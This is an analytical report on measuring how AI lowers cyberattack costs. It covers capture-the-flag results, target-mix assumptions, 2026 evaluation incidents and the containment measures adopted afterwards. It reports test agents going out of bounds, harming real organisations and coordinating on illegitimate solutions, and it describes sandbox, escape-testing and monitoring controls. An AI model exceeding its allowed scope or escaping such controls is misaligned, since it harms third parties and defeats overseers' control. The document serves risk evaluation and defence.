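Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, propose testing whether AI reduces the resources an attack requires. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, think the main danger from advanced AI in hacking is that stages of an attack that used to take a lot of money, time or expertise could come to need little. This view is close to the economic argument about weak targets, but it applies equally to sophisticated attacks.

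They borrow an idea from the measurement of inflation, in which statisticians price the same basket of goods every year. Their basket contains typical cyberattacks, and the method has four steps:

1. Choose attacks that represent what happens in the real world.
2. Find the bottlenecks, which are the stages that cost attackers the most.
3. Build tests of whether a model makes those stages cheaper.
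4. Run the tests and combine the results into a score for how much the model lowers the cost of attacking.

For the first step, Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on records of past breaches. They chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-days, favouring those that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. Some of the data came from state-linked groups that had used Google's Gemini models, so the selection may represent ordinary criminals less well.

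Ten of Google's hacking experts estimated what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it needed at least 10% of the total resources. The most expensive bottleneck was usually weaponization (preparing the exploit or malware). It was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and took 36% of the resources on average, which came to about $207,000, or roughly 100 days of work at an assumed salary of $500,000. Reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) was a bottleneck in seven attacks and took 19%.

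These results probably reflect the choice of attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues picked cases with exceptionally high impact, including Stuxnet and SolarWinds, whose makers had to build a lot. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password has no exploit to prepare. Even among the 13 cases, the attackers' costs in large data breaches, such as the one at Equifax, were spread more evenly across the stages.

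For the tests themselves, the researchers used 50 private capture-the-flag tasks from Pattern Labs, the company now called Irregular. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them, including both of the simplest but only one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate varied widely between skills:

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
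| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting software flaws | 6% |

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and did not yet enable breakthroughs. They also thought evaluators had focused on exploiting flaws and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access to a hacked network.

The pattern of strengths has since reversed. On Irregular's short tasks in 2026, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws but only about half the time at avoiding detection. The two sets of tasks differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a defender who planned around the 2025 results would have prepared for the wrong improvement. Evaluators would need to repeat the exercise with each generation of models, as the researchers intended.

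The framework is still the most developed published proposal for measuring what AI does to the cost of an attack. But its detailed results are success rates and a chart of the stages where costs might fall, so they don't show how much money an attacker would save. The researchers weight techniques by how often attackers use them, but they don't count the systems on which each technique would work. An evaluator would have to add that count to estimate how many weak targets a model lets attackers exploit.

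### Unknown proportions, saturated tests and release decisions

Nobody knows the true mix of weak and hardened systems, and the result of a realistic test would depend heavily on it. Suppose that a new model gets into every easy target, 70% of moderately difficult ones and 40% of hardened ones, while a cheap model gets into 95%, 40% and none. The table shows the share of all targets each model would get into under two guesses about the mix.

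| Easy / moderate / hardened targets | New model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 85% | 69% |
| 10% / 30% / 60% | 55% | 22% |

The new model adds little when most targets are easy, but it enters more than twice as many systems as the cheap model when most are hardened. An evaluator could get either result by choosing the mix of targets, and current scans don't show which mix is right. Evaluators can limit the problem by publishing results for each kind of target separately, so that others can apply better proportions when they have them. Even then, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* cautions that it's unclear how well an ability shown in one setting carries over to another.

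Easy tests also quickly stop distinguishing between models. Measuring cost per success helps for a while, but eventually it will stop being informative too. If an attacker spends $4 on the model and $50 on servers, stolen accounts and his own time, a model that costs nothing would reduce his total by only 7%.

The most practical objection to testing models on weak targets is that a developer may have no use for the results. If criminals can already break into these targets with a cheap open-weight model, holding back a new model won't protect them. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 shortly before its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights, but the decision to release it was Moonshot's.

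This is a strong objection to using such tests to decide on a single release. It's weaker for policies like Google's, which compares the harm from a model with a world that has no generative AI at all, so a developer can't use rivals' models as an excuse. Defenders and insurers need the results too. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a defender can't work out what to buy or fix from a high score on a difficult hacking puzzle. An insurer or a hospital would learn more from how much it costs to break into a network like its own.

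Neither sort of test measures how often attacks will happen, which depends on who has the model and what they want. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the research, warns that even several measures of ability combined don't estimate the probability of a real incident.

### Why evaluators can't use the real internet

Evaluators could avoid guessing the proportions if they let agents attack real systems. In many countries this would be a crime without the owners' permission, and the accidents of 2026 showed that agents can harm real organisations even when testers give them simulated targets. The main organisations involved have since made their tests less open to the outside world.

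AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and acknowledged in its incident report that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. After the incident, it paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October 1, it had tightened its controls on internet access, added monitoring that can block actions during a test, and reviewed how it designs tests. It then resumed most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

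Anthropic had relied mostly on a single protection, the setup of the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several new ones, which the company also asks outside testers to adopt when they work with unreleased models whose safeguards are reduced:

- The environment has no internet access by default, and testers check this before each evaluation.
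- Before the evaluation, the model tries to escape from the environment under close human supervision, so that testers can fix any weakness it finds.
- Testers confirm that each task has a solution.
- The prompt tells the model what it must not do. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas a statement that there is no connection becomes false.
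- A monitor watches the run and ends it if the model goes out of bounds.

OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its test environments and now requires automated monitoring of the reasoning that its more capable models write down during tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that after the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI (2026) also promised to review how it agrees on the scope and stopping conditions of tests by outside partners.

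These changes make some tests of peak skill harder to run. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the benchmark behind the Hugging Face incident, and some of its tasks may have no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another while going out of bounds. Agents are more likely to look for an illegitimate solution when they can't find a legitimate one. But evaluators testing whether a model can discover a zero-day in a real product can't always confirm beforehand that one exists.

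Tests of weak targets should be easier to contain, since the designers plant the weaknesses and know they work. Cutting off internet access still makes these tests less realistic, because a real attacker can look up published flaws and download tools. Evaluators can copy much of that material into the closed environment, as Luo and colleagues did with a collection of ready-made exploits, but an agent will then find only what they included.

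### Restricting models or reducing exposure

If the danger comes from rare skill, it makes sense to control who can use the models that have it. Murphy and Stone point out that someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs a laboratory, while a hacker can attack from a laptop. A government therefore has few physical supplies to control, and access to the strongest models is one of the few things anyone can restrict. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options if it publishes the weights.

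Restrictions mostly delay attackers, because open-weight models tend to catch up with today's best closed ones within months. Other developers may also be less strict. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with exploits or attacks. A six-month delay still helps a company that installs updates within weeks, but is much less useful to one that leaves the same server untouched for years.

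Murphy and Stone give a reason to expect this gap to widen. They cite Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. But a system that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who spends enough can find nearly all of them. Large technology companies may reach that point with AI's help, but a small manufacturer with no security staff won't, no matter how long governments and developers delay the next model.

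People who worry more about weak targets would focus on reducing their number. Safer default settings require the least of owners. If every camera came with its own random password, owners would be protected from an attack like Mirai without having to read the manual, although cameras already in use would stay as they are. For existing systems, notifying the owners can help if they can be identified. Small organisations may also need money or practical help, such as the subsidised audits that Murphy and Stone recommend.

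After its own incident, AISI mainly recommended measures of this kind, even though much of its testing concerns peak skill. It urged organisations to sign up for the NCSC's free Early Warning service, make security a board responsibility, and require suppliers to meet Cyber Essentials, a British standard for basic protection.

Reducing exposure also gives some protection against skilled attackers. If a company takes a remote-login page off the public internet, an outsider can't attack the page directly, even with a zero-day. But many services have to stay public, and a user can still let an attacker in by opening a malicious web page or file. Tight restrictions on strong models could slow the repair of weak systems, because defenders use these models too. AISI, for example, has used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform.

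Evaluations could help governments choose between ways of reducing exposure. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest judging a defence by how much it raises the cost of an AI-assisted attack. A tester could run the same agent against a simulated small company before and after it adopts two-factor login. If the cost per successful attack rose from $50 to $5,000, many such companies would no longer be worth attacking, but if it rose to only $60, a government would do better to subsidise a different defence.
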